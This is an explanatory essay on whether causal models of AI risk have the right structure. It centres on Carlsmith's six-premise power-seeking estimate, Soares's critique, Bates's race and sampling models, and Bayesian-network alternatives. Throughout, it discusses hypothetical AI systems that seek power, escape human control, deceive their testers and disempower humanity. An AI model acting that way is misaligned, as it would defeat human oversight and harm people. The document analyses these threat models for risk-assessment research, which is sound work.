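# How to check whether a causal model of AI risk has the right structure

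## What a causal model of AI risk contains and how its structure can be wrong

A causal model of AI risk is a diagram of the events that could lead from the development of advanced AI to a catastrophe, with a probability for each event. Researchers build these models by hand. A computer can't learn the diagram from statistics because the catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI systems, have never happened. Companies and regulators can use a finished model's estimate of the risk to compare safety measures or to decide whether a system is safe enough to release.

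The estimate can be wrong because a number in the diagram is inaccurate or because the diagram misrepresents how the catastrophe would come about. Better numbers won't fix an error in the diagram, which is usually harder to find because the arithmetic works the same way whether or not the diagram is right.

### Nodes, arrows and conditional probabilities

The diagram is a causal graph. Its nodes stand for events or quantities, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first influences the second. The arrows cannot form a loop. A small example has three nodes: whether competition between AI companies is intense or mild, whether a company tests its new system thoroughly, and whether it releases a dangerous system. One arrow runs from competition to testing and another from competition to release.

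A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has occurred. For example, P(release | intense competition) is the probability of a dangerous release given intense competition. Suppose competition is intense with probability 0.5. Under intense competition, the company tests thoroughly with probability 0.2 and releases a dangerous system with probability 0.6. Under mild competition, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

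With these tables filled in, the graph is a Bayesian network, in which each node has a table of probabilities with one row for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. To find the probability of a particular set of values for all the nodes, the modeller multiplies one entry from each node's table. For example, intense competition, poor testing and a dangerous release occur together with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24. The overall probability of a dangerous release is a sum over both levels of competition, 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. By leaving out an arrow between testing and release, the modeller assumes that testing carries no information about release once the level of competition is known.

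Judea Pearl formalised Bayesian networks as a language for reasoning with probabilities, and people have since used them in medical diagnosis, fault detection and intelligence analysis. A practical drawback is that their probability tables grow quickly. In a network of yes-or-no nodes, a node with five arrows pointing to it needs a table of 32 rows, and each further arrow doubles that number.

One more piece of mathematics is necessary, the chain rule. The probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A times the probability of B given A, and for a longer string of events the rule repeats:

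P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

If A happens in 65 of 100 possible futures, and B happens in 80% of those 65, then both happen in 52.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this type applies the chain rule once. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) asked how likely AI systems are to disempower humanity by 2070. His argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy (advanced capability). They also make and carry out plans (agentic planning) and understand what they would gain from having power over people (strategic awareness). The argument has six premises, each conditional on all the earlier ones.

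| Premise, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 0.208 |
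| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 0.65 | 0.135 |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.051 |

The result is about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, without giving new figures for the six premises. In November 2025, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the probability of AI destroying humanity's whole future was in the double digits, without referring to the premises or to 2070.

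This model is conjunctive, meaning that catastrophe requires every one of several steps, whereas in a disjunctive model any one of several routes is enough. The argument's causal graph has six nodes and fifteen arrows, since every premise points to every later one. A full Bayesian network on that graph would need 63 probabilities. Carlsmith supplied only six, because he estimated each premise only for the case where all the earlier ones are true. Because no arrow is missing, the graph implies no independence that anyone could test.

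### Structure and parameters

The structure of a model is the choice of nodes, arrows, outcome and rule of combination, which the modeller makes before entering any numbers. A parameter is a number that goes into that structure, such as the 0.40 for disempowerment. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same distinction in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They separate scenario building, which maps the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, from risk estimation, which assigns likelihoods and severities to those steps. They criticise most existing work for doing one without the other.

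When Carlsmith assigned low-end and high-end probabilities to all six premises, the resulting risk estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Every estimate in that range comes from multiplying the probabilities of the same six premises. Varying those probabilities therefore does not measure structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether these are the right premises.

Some reviewers of the report had this doubt. Open Philanthropy asked other researchers for their own probabilities, and a team that later turned the argument into interactive software reports in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* that the median reviewer's figures implied a risk of 9.15%. A few entries in the team's table are blank because those reviewers were reluctant to accept the decomposition at all, and a median over the remaining reviewers cannot reflect that objection.

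Structural choices are also hard to undo, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew this conclusion from a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and governance. The participants reached no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which kind of AI risk. When two groups model the same scenario with different diagrams, comparing their results is itself difficult.

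A structure can be wrong in at least seven ways.

| Structural error | Example in a model of AI risk |
|---|---|
| A missing node | A model of cyberattacks has a node for the attackers' AI tools and none for the defenders' |
| A missing or reversed arrow | A modeller draws an arrow from strict regulation to accidents, when in fact accidents led to the regulation |
| A wrong rule of combination | A modeller multiplies the probabilities of an engineered pandemic and an AI takeover, although either would be a catastrophe without the other |
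| An omitted route to the outcome | A model of "AI catastrophe" covers misaligned systems and leaves out people who use obedient systems to seize power |
| Ignored time or feedback | The probability that society contains a rogue system stays the same after a serious accident as before it |
| A badly defined outcome | Two experts give probabilities for "loss of control", and one of them means a brief outage while the other means permanent disempowerment |
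| The wrong level of detail | An attack model has forty steps, and its authors have evidence for five of them |

Carlsmith's model shows how some of these arise even in careful work. Feedback is one example. He devotes several pages to how early failures could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and he expects a good number of such warnings before any failure on the trillion-dollar scale. All of this has to go into the single figure of 0.65 for the premise about high-impact power-seeking. As Porgo, Norris and colleagues (2019) use the term in *The use of mathematical modeling studies for evidence synthesis and guideline development*, a glossary for health researchers, the six-premise argument is a static model because none of its variables changes with time. A dynamic version would need a node for each period, so that an accident in one year could alter the chance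 of containment in the next. Jackson and colleagues regard this as feasible but demanding, because it multiplies the number of parameters to estimate.

The outcome is hard to define as well. Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to civilisation. Whether disempowerment meets that definition is partly a moral question, so he gives it its own premise, and a reader who disagrees can change that premise's probability without changing the others. He admits that the premises are still too imprecise for a prediction market.

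The wrong level of detail is perhaps the easiest error to overlook. In an appendix, Carlsmith compressed the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 0.65, 0.35 and 0.20, whose product is 4.6%. This version drops the premise about incentives, so it also covers futures in which somebody builds dangerous systems without strong incentives to do so. Its probability should therefore be at least as high as the 5.1% from the six-premise version, but it is lower. Carlsmith regards differences of that size as noise. However, he had tried to keep his figures consistent, and by his own account he was already used to thinking in six steps. Someone who started with the three premises might have reached a figure much further from 5.1%.

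### What the chain rule does and does not guarantee

The chain rule makes it valid to multiply many conditional probabilities, although critics of long conjunctive arguments sometimes write as if doing so were itself a mistake. The rule holds for any events, whatever their causal order. Because P(A) × P(B | A) equals P(B) × P(A | B), Carlsmith could have started with the catastrophe and worked backwards to the incentives, and with suitable numbers the product would have been the same. A correct product is therefore no evidence that the arrows are right. Errors come instead from the numbers, from what the product leaves out, and from how people use it.

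A modeller who labels a step's probability as conditional on the earlier steps must also estimate it that way. Suppose that aligning AI systems with human intentions is either hard or easy, with equal probability. Three steps towards catastrophe each have probability 0.8 if it is hard and 0.2 if it is easy, and are otherwise independent. Each step's overall probability is then 0.5, and multiplying the three together gives 0.125. But the true probability that all three happen is 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.26, more than twice as much. The chain rule gives the same answer if the modeller updates after each step. Once the first step has happened, alignment is probably hard, which raises the probability of the second step to 0.68. Once the second has also happened, the probability of the third rises to 0.76, and 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.76 = 0.26.

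Carlsmith warns of this danger himself, saying that people may fail to imagine properly that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. He tries to avoid this in his own reasoning on the power-seeking premise, where he says that the probability rises a lot once the two premises before it hold. But no one can tell from the product whether it rose enough. The problem is often cruder in newer models. According to Jackson and colleagues, most modellers assume that their parameters are independent, and rarely have grounds for it. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. The number of pairs to consider grows quickly, from ten among five parameters to forty-five among ten.

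Carlsmith also mentions a bias caused by the number of premises. Many people hesitate to give any claim about the future a probability above, say, 0.9. If every premise gets 0.9, the product is 0.53 with six premises and 0.28 with twelve, whatever the premises are about. Using fewer premises doesn't reliably fix this, because a short argument can leave necessary conditions unstated.

Even perfect numbers give only the probability of the conjunction, that is, of a future in which all six premises are true. Catastrophe can also arrive when one of them is false. Carlsmith gives examples: a laboratory might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system that falls short of his definition might seek power all the same. For this reason he calls his figure a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI alone. The complete sum is

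P(catastrophe) = 0.051 + 0.949 × P(catastrophe | at least one premise is false)

Carlsmith would add one or two percentage points for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit his premises, which implies that the last term is 1% or 2%. If it were 5%, the total would be close to 10%, about double the published product. The six premises do not help determine which figure is right. The last term also has to cover routes that Carlsmith deliberately excluded, such as AI systems that give the wrong people power.

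Then there is the use of a model to predict what a safety measure would achieve. Return to the example of competition, testing and release, and imagine a modeller who never thought of competition and drew only an arrow from testing to release. Accurate data would give this modeller two accurate conditional probabilities. A dangerous release occurs in 28% of cases with thorough testing and in 52% of cases without it. Half of all companies test thoroughly, so the overall figure comes out at 40%, which is also correct. Now a government makes thorough testing compulsory. The two-node model predicts that dangerous releases will fall to 28%. In the invented world they stay at 40%, because thorough testing was merely a sign of mild competition and had no effect of its own. (Real testing presumably does some good; the example removes its effect to isolate the error.)

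Observing that a company tests thoroughly is different from forcing it to, and Pearl developed a separate calculus for interventions such as forcing. Porgo and colleagues draw a related distinction between mechanistic and phenomenological models. A mechanistic model describes how an effect comes about, so the modeller can use it to try out an intervention, whereas a phenomenological model only describes how variables are associated.

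The same caution applies to Carlsmith's chain. A policy that cut the probability of strong incentives from 0.80 to 0.40 would halve the product, to 2.6%, only if every later probability stayed the same. Carlsmith expects less responsible developers to deploy risky systems first. If the policy discouraged only the cautious companies, the less responsible ones would remain, and the probability of a disaster, given that anyone still had strong incentives to build, could rise.

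### The models that exist now

AI risk models now differ in structure as much as in subject. The broadest is the map in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), which is meant to cover the main hypotheses and disagreements in the whole debate about catastrophic AI risk: how high-level machine intelligence might arise, how fast it might improve itself, whether training could produce systems with unintended goals, what safety research could change, and which failures might follow. The project team extended an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah and built the map in software that accepts probabilities. An arrow means that information about one node should change the estimate for the next, whether or not one causes the other. The map is therefore useful for locating a disagreement, but a modeller who wants to predict the effect of a policy would first have to establish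 which arrows are causal.

SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risk, took a narrower approach in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) treats risk as the product of three terms: how often somebody starts a harmful sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to run to its end, and how much harm results. In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year. Each attack has a 2% chance of success and would cause $2 million of damage if it succeeded, so the expected damage is $20 million a year.

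The method has six steps. The modellers choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and means of attack, and break each scenario into measurable parts. They estimate the risk without AI and select indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark scores. Experts then estimate how far a given score would raise each part. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation draws values at random from the experts' ranges many thousands of times to produce a distribution for the total risk. Barrett, Murray and colleagues used the method to build nine models of cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). The steps in these models come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of tactics real attackers use. The estimate covers only the scenarios the modellers selected, and Murray and colleagues do not claim that the method suits diffuse harms such as labour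 market disruption.

In January 2026, Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley proposed using Bayesian networks to judge when an AI system has made a cyber risk intolerable (*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*). AI companies mostly judge this by capability thresholds, such as the ability to find unknown software flaws without human help. The Berkeley group would instead put capabilities, attackers' behaviour and defences in one network, and update the probability of crossing a threshold as evidence arrives. Their case study breaks AI-assisted phishing into measurable variables, such as the realism and volume of the messages. However, an ordinary Bayesian network has no loops, so it needs extensions to represent how attackers and defenders continually respond to each other over time.

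### No outcomes to check against

None of the modellers above can check a model of catastrophe against past outcomes, the way an insurer can compare a model of flood risk with records of floods. The workshop report by Jackson and colleagues describes this as a dilemma, because nobody can show that a risk model is valid without the outcomes it is meant to prevent. Near misses might serve as a substitute, but records of them are poor. Even for ordinary cybercrime, sources differ widely on the damage, and incident databases seldom note whether the attacker used AI. Murray and colleagues report the same shortage of data on harm that AI has caused, with a partial exception for biological weapons, where the absence of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper limit.

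Waiting for the outcome would not help much either. If no catastrophe has happened by 2070, that result would favour a model that gave a 5% risk over one that gave a 40% risk by a factor of about 1.6 (0.95/0.60), which is weak evidence after half a century. Checking the individual premises would be more informative, since people could by then see whether APS systems existed and whether they had caused trillion-dollar damage.

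Under these conditions, a "correct" structure is best taken to mean one that is adequate for a stated use. Jackson and colleagues note that a model may be sufficient for one purpose and inadequate for another. Someone arguing that the risk from AI is too large to ignore can rely on a lower bound, so omitted routes to harm don't weaken the argument. A regulator who wants to certify that the risk is below 10% needs an upper bound, which the same omissions would invalidate. For a funder choosing between two safety measures, the total may hardly matter as long as the model ranks the measures correctly, but a reversed arrow or a hidden common cause could put them in the wrong order.

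## Rival structures that have been proposed for AI risk

Few people have built another model of the catastrophe that Carlsmith described. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates searched the archives of two online forums for models that laid out the steps to an AI catastrophe and gave each step a probability. He reports finding eleven, of which one was Carlsmith's and ten were reviews that put different numbers into Carlsmith's structure. The rival models, some of them only sketches, differ from Carlsmith's in how the steps combine, whether their timing matters and whether the steps share causes.

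### Soares's numbers in Carlsmith's structure

In November 2021 Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, together with Carlsmith's replies. He worked from the three-premise version in Carlsmith's appendix:

- By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. Carlsmith gave this 0.65 and Soares 0.85.
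- Given that, it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith gave this 0.35 and Soares 0.95.
- Given both, the deployed systems disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave this 0.20 and Soares 0.95.

Soares's probabilities multiply to 77%, and Carlsmith's multiply to 5%. Soares also gave estimates for the six-premise version, quickly and to the nearest 5%, of 0.85, 1.00, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 and 1.00, so we have both men's numbers for both structures.

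| | Six premises | Three premises |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's probabilities | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Soares's probabilities | 69% | 77% |

The number of premises makes little difference here. Replacing Carlsmith's probabilities with Soares's adds 64 percentage points in the six-premise version and 72 in the three-premise version. Shortening the argument adds 8 points with Soares's probabilities and subtracts half a point with Carlsmith's. The choice between these two structures accounts for at most about a tenth of the gap between 5% and 77%.

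Rohin Shah, whose diagram the MTAIR team extended, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he had assigned his own probabilities to Carlsmith's premises before looking at Carlsmith's figures. He got 3%, and later thought 4% was more accurate. Estimates based on the same six premises thus range from 3% to 69%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives Soares a result 13 times Carlsmith's, and most of the difference comes from two premises. Soares gives 0.90 for the difficulty of alignment, where Carlsmith gives 0.40, and 0.95 for the step from trillion-dollar damage to full disempowerment, where Carlsmith again gives 0.40. Together these two premises account for a factor of 5.3, and the other four account for a factor of 2.5.

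On alignment, Soares thinks the problem only has to be too hard to solve between the first sufficiently capable system and the moment somebody deploys one; it need not be uniquely difficult. He expects developers under pressure to deploy systems with visible flaws. Carlsmith expects researchers to have years to work with systems similar enough to the dangerous ones to learn something useful. On disempowerment, Soares doubts that a disaster would make society respond sensibly. He cites the coronavirus pandemic, which he predicted would not even lead governments to ban research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but answered that the much smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had provoked strong reactions against nuclear power.

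One of Soares's arguments concerns structure. He thinks few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone, which would make the events in Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises almost the same. Carlsmith replied that he was considering changing his fifth premise to reflect a stronger correlation. Raising that premise's probability from 0.40 to 0.95, with everything else unchanged, would increase his total from 5.1% to 12%.

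The correlation alone does not justify that increase. Carlsmith's figures imply a probability of 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.26 that power-seeking passes both levels, given the earlier premises. If power-seeking that passes the first level nearly always passes the second, he could keep the 0.26 by lowering the trillion-dollar premise to 0.27, since 0.27 × 0.95 is also about 0.26, and the total would stay at 5%. A modeller who accepts Soares's point still has to decide whether the correlation means that disempowerment is more likely or that smaller disasters are less likely.

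### The multiple stage fallacy

The table shows that the two men chose different numbers, but not why. Soares suspects that Carlsmith's numbers are low because of the structure he put them into. This error is called the multiple stage fallacy, which Carlsmith traces to Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. Someone commits it by splitting a claim into many stages, giving each a moderately uncertain probability, and multiplying these into a small number that mostly reflects how many stages there were. In Soares's example, the statistician Nate Silver made a forecast by dividing Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

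If a forecaster gives every premise a probability of about 0.5, the conclusion of an argument with n premises gets a probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Soares observes that 5% is close to the geometric mean of these two figures, and he worries that the probabilities in the report mostly result from this effect.

The crudest form of the charge doesn't hold for Carlsmith. If it did, his estimate would have risen eightfold when he went from six premises to three, but it fell slightly. His typical premise (the geometric mean) dropped from 0.61 to 0.36, as it should when each premise covers more claims. This is weak evidence, though, because he already had the longer version in mind. A better test would give the two versions to separate groups of people who had seen neither.

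Soares found some of the effect in his own answers. He predicted that his answer would be lower with six premises, and it was, at 69% instead of 77%.

As a remedy, he proposes letting the later probabilities become extreme. If the future passes through the first two stages that somebody named in advance, that person probably understood what was driving events, and the remaining stages become much more likely. Carlsmith agreed and offered some candidates for the driving force: a very fast rise in AI capabilities, general incompetence in society's response, or that "Eliezer is right about stuff in general". He added that some pairs of premises have no obvious connection in the world itself. For example, when advanced AI arrives has little to do with how hard alignment is, so any correlation between them would come mostly from finding out whose general view of the subject was right.

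Carlsmith does not accept that an argument is suspect because it has many stages, since some claims really are conjunctive. For example, the probability that somebody will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning during a shark attack is tiny, and multiplying is the right way to find it. He thinks modellers should choose stages that reflect exactly as much conjunction as the claim contains. He thinks three is close to the minimum for AI risk, because reasonable people can be separately unsure whether advanced AI will arrive, whether alignment will be a serious problem and whether humanity will fail to solve it. He also points out that a bias in one method of estimation does not show that another method is better.

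His most useful suggestion is to turn any common driver into a premise. If Trump's chances depended mainly on whether he was an unusually effective campaigner, the forecaster should ask that directly and add a branch for cases where he wins without being one. This adds a node to the causal graph that points to several of the old ones. The fallacy is a good reason to look for such nodes, but it can't establish that a particular estimate is too low. To do that, a critic has to identify a conditional probability that should be higher, as Soares tried to do in the first part of his comments.

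### Conditions for catastrophe and conditions for survival

Soares's second structural objection was about which outcome, catastrophe or safety, should require several conditions to hold together. To guard against framing effects, Carlsmith had restated his argument as a list of ways things could go well, and arrived at a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. Soares replied that this is not an independent check. Humanity is still safe in the restated version if any one of the premises fails, so the structure is the same as before and the 95% is just 100% minus 5%.

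Soares argued that a real alternative would list several things that all have to go right. His example used at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might assign these probabilities of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.60, which gives a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares stressed that these were not his own numbers. The example shows how a cautious-looking forecaster can arrive at a high risk as easily as a low one.

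Carlsmith answered that the risk estimate depends on whether survival requires all three conditions. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If survival is certain when all three conditions hold and has a 30% chance when at least one fails, its overall probability is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.30 ≈ 0.46, and the risk falls from 77.5% to 54%.

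All of Carlsmith's premises hold in 5% of futures, and all three survival conditions hold in 22.5%, on the illustrative numbers. If Carlsmith's premises guarantee catastrophe and the survival conditions guarantee survival, no future can meet both lists, and more than 72% of futures meet neither in full. Carlsmith's multiplication counts nearly all of these futures as safe and the survival model counts all of them as catastrophes, but multiplying the probabilities in either model can't show which is right.

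Carlsmith considered this remainder and argued that almost any scenario in which AI systems take power involves trillion-dollar damage and full disempowerment, and that most involve strong incentives and a hard alignment problem. He could think of exceptions, such as an easy alignment problem that people mishandle anyway, but doubted that they made up more than half of the risk. If they made up exactly half, his total would be about 10%, still far below 77%.

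Soares developed the opposing view in his July 2022 essay *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's article *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, his model is disjunctive, in contrast to Carlsmith's. A conjunctive model can't give a higher probability than that of its least likely condition, while a disjunctive model can't give a lower one than that of its most likely condition. With three independent conditions at 0.4 each, a conjunctive model gives 6.4% and a disjunctive model gives 78%.

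The article calls both types simplifications, because a disaster might happen if conditions 1 and 2 both hold, or if condition 3 holds alone. With the same probability of 0.4 for each condition, that mixed model gives a 50% probability of disaster. Soares did not give a probability for each of his conditions, so it is unclear how much his disjunctive structure would change the estimate.

### A race between catastrophe and alignment

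Carlsmith's premises share a deadline of 2070, but his model doesn't represent when anything happens before then. Bates discussed this omission in a companion essay to *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. He compared the model to a hurdler running alone, who only has to clear every hurdle. In reality, other events could happen first. If researchers solve alignment or a pandemic destroys civilisation, an out-of-control AI can no longer cause the catastrophe.

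Bates kept Carlsmith's chain as far as he could and gave each arrow a duration. His model is a race between three outcomes, which are a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a complete solution to alignment, and an unrelated catastrophe. The last group includes asteroids, pandemics, a permanent totalitarian government and deliberate misuse of AI. He ran the model thousands of times and recorded which outcome came first. He fixed the probability of each step at its average and drew the durations at random from survey answers, so that any change in the result would come from timing alone.

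Bates's 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk gave a median date of between 2054 and 2057 for a catastrophe, depending on how he asked, and 2060 for alignment. Respondents put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at just under 10% if somebody builds advanced AI. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* gives 18.7% for what seems to be the same quantity, so the change is more informative than the level. For the race, Bates assumed that advanced AI would arrive by 2070.

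The risk was 9.8% without the race and 6.7% with it, a fall of about a third. One sentence of the essay calls the change an increase of roughly 30%, but by these figures it is a decrease. Bates also moved the arrival of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070, which roughly halved the risk because alignment researchers had more time.

A simpler version of the race shows where the reduction comes from. Suppose that catastrophe and alignment are both certain to arrive if nothing stops them, and that each has a constant chance per year of arriving, r꜀ for catastrophe and rₐ for alignment. For catastrophe to win at time t, it must arrive then and alignment must not have arrived earlier. Adding up over all times gives

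P(catastrophe first) = ∫ r꜀ · e^(−r꜀t) · e^(−rₐt) dt = r꜀ / (r꜀ + rₐ)

With a constant rate, the median wait is ln 2 divided by the rate. Counting from 2022, the median dates of 2055 and 2060 are 33 and 38 years away, so

P(catastrophe first) = (1/33) / (1/33 + 1/38) = 38/71 ≈ 0.54

Accounting for the spread of possible dates nearly halves the probability that catastrophe comes first. A modeller who compared only the medians would put it at 1, because 33 is less than 38. The reduction is this large because constant yearly chances imply a very wide spread. If each date instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years, independently of the other, catastrophe would come first with probability 0.76. With a standard deviation of one year, it would almost certainly come first.

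Bates's result therefore depends on whether his simulation drew the two dates together or separately. Suppose one respondent expects catastrophe in 2040 and alignment in 2045, and another expects them in 2060 and 2065. Both believe that catastrophe will come first. But if a simulation draws the two dates separately, a quarter of its runs will pair catastrophe in 2060 with alignment in 2045, so that alignment comes first. Bates describes picking values at random from the survey answers, which suggests that his simulation drew the dates separately. If so, part of the fall to 6.7% comes from mixing the dates of people who disagree about when advanced AI will arrive.

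The race may also discount the risk twice for the same reason. A respondent may give a low probability of disempowerment because she expects researchers to solve alignment in time, and the race then lowers that probability again to allow for the same solution. Bates's survey did not tell respondents whether to allow for other disasters that might come first, and he found that they had interpreted this differently. Some of the probability that the race removes from AI risk goes to nuclear war or totalitarian rule, and that part of the reduction does not make humanity better off.

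Bates acknowledged several ways in which his model is worse than Carlsmith's. It would mislead if progress on alignment depends on money or expertise instead of time, whereas Carlsmith's leaves that question open. It also assumes that alignment arrives in a single step and removes the risk completely, which Bates later thought too strict. Carlsmith's chain can more easily accommodate a gradual process, because a modeller can divide its steps into smaller ones. Neither model handles government responses well, but Bates thought his own more likely to give a precise but wrong answer. His model is also far more complicated. He still preferred it for questions that involve a date, such as the risk given that advanced AI arrives by 2070.

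### Steps that share a cause

The race concerns events that can prevent one another. Steps can also share a hidden cause, as in the earlier example of alignment being either hard or easy. How much this matters depends on the number of steps and on whether the cause pushes them in the same direction. Suppose that a hidden condition, such as AI systems being good at deceiving the people who test them, is present half the time, and that each of two steps has probability 0.7 when it is present and 0.1 otherwise. Each step has an overall probability of 0.4. If the steps were independent, both would happen with probability 0.16, but here the probability is

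0.5 × 0.7² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.25

The error grows with the number of steps. Six steps that each have a 40% probability will all happen with probability 0.4% if they are independent and 5.9% if they share the hidden condition, which is about 14 times as high.

Dependence can also lower the risk. If the condition raises the probability of one step to 0.7 and lowers that of the other to 0.1, and its absence does the reverse, both steps happen with probability 0.07 whether or not the condition holds. Obvious misbehaviour by early AI systems might make costly accidents more likely but a final loss of control less likely, because people would respond to the accidents.

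*Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, an essay by a specialist in modelling complex inferences, replaces Carlsmith's chain with a Bayesian network in which several steps share causes. The essay overstates the case for this change by claiming that multiplying a chain of probabilities implies a single causal path, since the chain rule holds for any events. Its network is still the most fully specified of the rival models discussed here.

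The model has five starting nodes, and the author gives the probability that each will be true by 2070: 0.65 that advanced AI is affordable to build, 0.65 that a workable design exists, 0.50 that developers can't recognise the system's dangerous features, 0.20 that the surrounding infrastructure is vulnerable enough for an AI to cause a catastrophe, and 0.40 that developers don't understand that infrastructure. These feed into nodes for misaligned goals, escape from human control, power to do harm, the incentive to build and deploy, and whether anyone builds the system. Catastrophe requires a system that exists, has misaligned goals, can escape control and has enough power. If all four conditions hold, catastrophe is almost certain when the incentive is strong and has a probability of 0.10 when it isn't.

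The author drew the probabilities from ranges 10,000 times for each year and reported a risk of 1.68% by 2070, give or take 1.25 points. If somebody has built the system by then, the risk is 5.32%. These figures are lower than Carlsmith's, but the author changed both the numbers and the structure. The essay includes its full tables, so we can separate their effects to some extent by working through the network with the central values and changing one feature at a time.

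| Version of the network | Risk by 2070 |
|---|---|
| As published, with central values only | 1.6% |
| Misaligned goals and escape from control no longer share a cause in developers' ignorance of the infrastructure | 1.5% |
| A single probability of 0.65 covers both affordability and design | 2.4% |
| Developers can never recognise the dangerous features | 2.9% |

The shared ignorance of infrastructure is the kind of common cause that the essay warns about, but it hardly affects the answer. The link between danger and incentive matters much more. In the network, developers who can see that a system has misaligned goals and can escape control have almost no incentive to deploy it, and this nearly halves the risk. Carlsmith and Soares argued over whether developers would deploy such a system, and Soares would expect many to do so.

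The third row looks like a mistake of the kind Soares described. Carlsmith gave a probability of 0.65 to APS systems being both possible and affordable to build. The network splits this premise into separate nodes for a workable design and for affordability, but keeps 0.65 for each. Because it treats the nodes as independent, the probability of both falls to 0.42.

### The 1.6% estimate and its fixed structure

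*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* changed the risk estimate substantially without changing the model's structure. Bates borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to explain why we see no alien civilisations. His 42 respondents had given probabilities for six steps similar to Carlsmith's, conditional on somebody building advanced AI. The average answers multiply to 18.7%. Bates instead picked one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times. His headline estimate of the risk was 1.6%.

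The 1.6% is a geometric mean, the 5,000th root of the product of all 5,000 results. The ordinary average is much higher. It must be close to 18.7%, the product of the average answers, because the simulation draws the six answers independently. The two means differ so much because one low answer makes a whole product low, and even an answer of 100% cannot raise it. About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, and around 5% of them were 50% or more.

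Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%. The probability of catastrophe is then the ordinary average, 15%. The geometric mean is 1.7%, and anyone who accepted bets at those odds would lose money on average. Bates acknowledged that he might be arguing for the wrong average and asked readers not to put too much emphasis on the 1.6%. He preferred to conclude that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. That can be true even if the overall probability of catastrophe is 15% or more, and the overall probability is usually what matters when deciding how much to spend on prevention.

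Bates knew that his conclusions depended on the model's structure, so he checked them by merging some of the six steps, leaving four. The geometric mean hardly changed, but it had to come out this way, because merging two steps by multiplying each respondent's two answers leaves the geometric mean of the final product the same, apart from random variation in the draws. The merged model is also still conjunctive, so it can't show what would happen if the steps were combined by a different rule.

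Suppose a model has three steps, and half of the experts give each step a probability of 0.1 while the other half give it 0.9. If catastrophe requires all three steps, Bates's method, which uses the geometric mean, gives a risk of 2.7%. If survival requires all three, it gives a 2.7% chance of survival, and hence a risk of about 97%. With the arithmetic mean for each step, the two risks are 12.5% and 87.5%. These are already far apart, and the geometric mean further exaggerates whichever conclusion the modeller built into the structure.

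Bates mentioned that another of his model's assumptions, that there is only one advanced AI system, could hide a disjunction. People might contain one system but fail to contain the next. If ten systems each carried an independent 1.6% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 15%. He thought his respondents probably had the most dangerous system in mind, in which case their figures would already allow for multiple systems.

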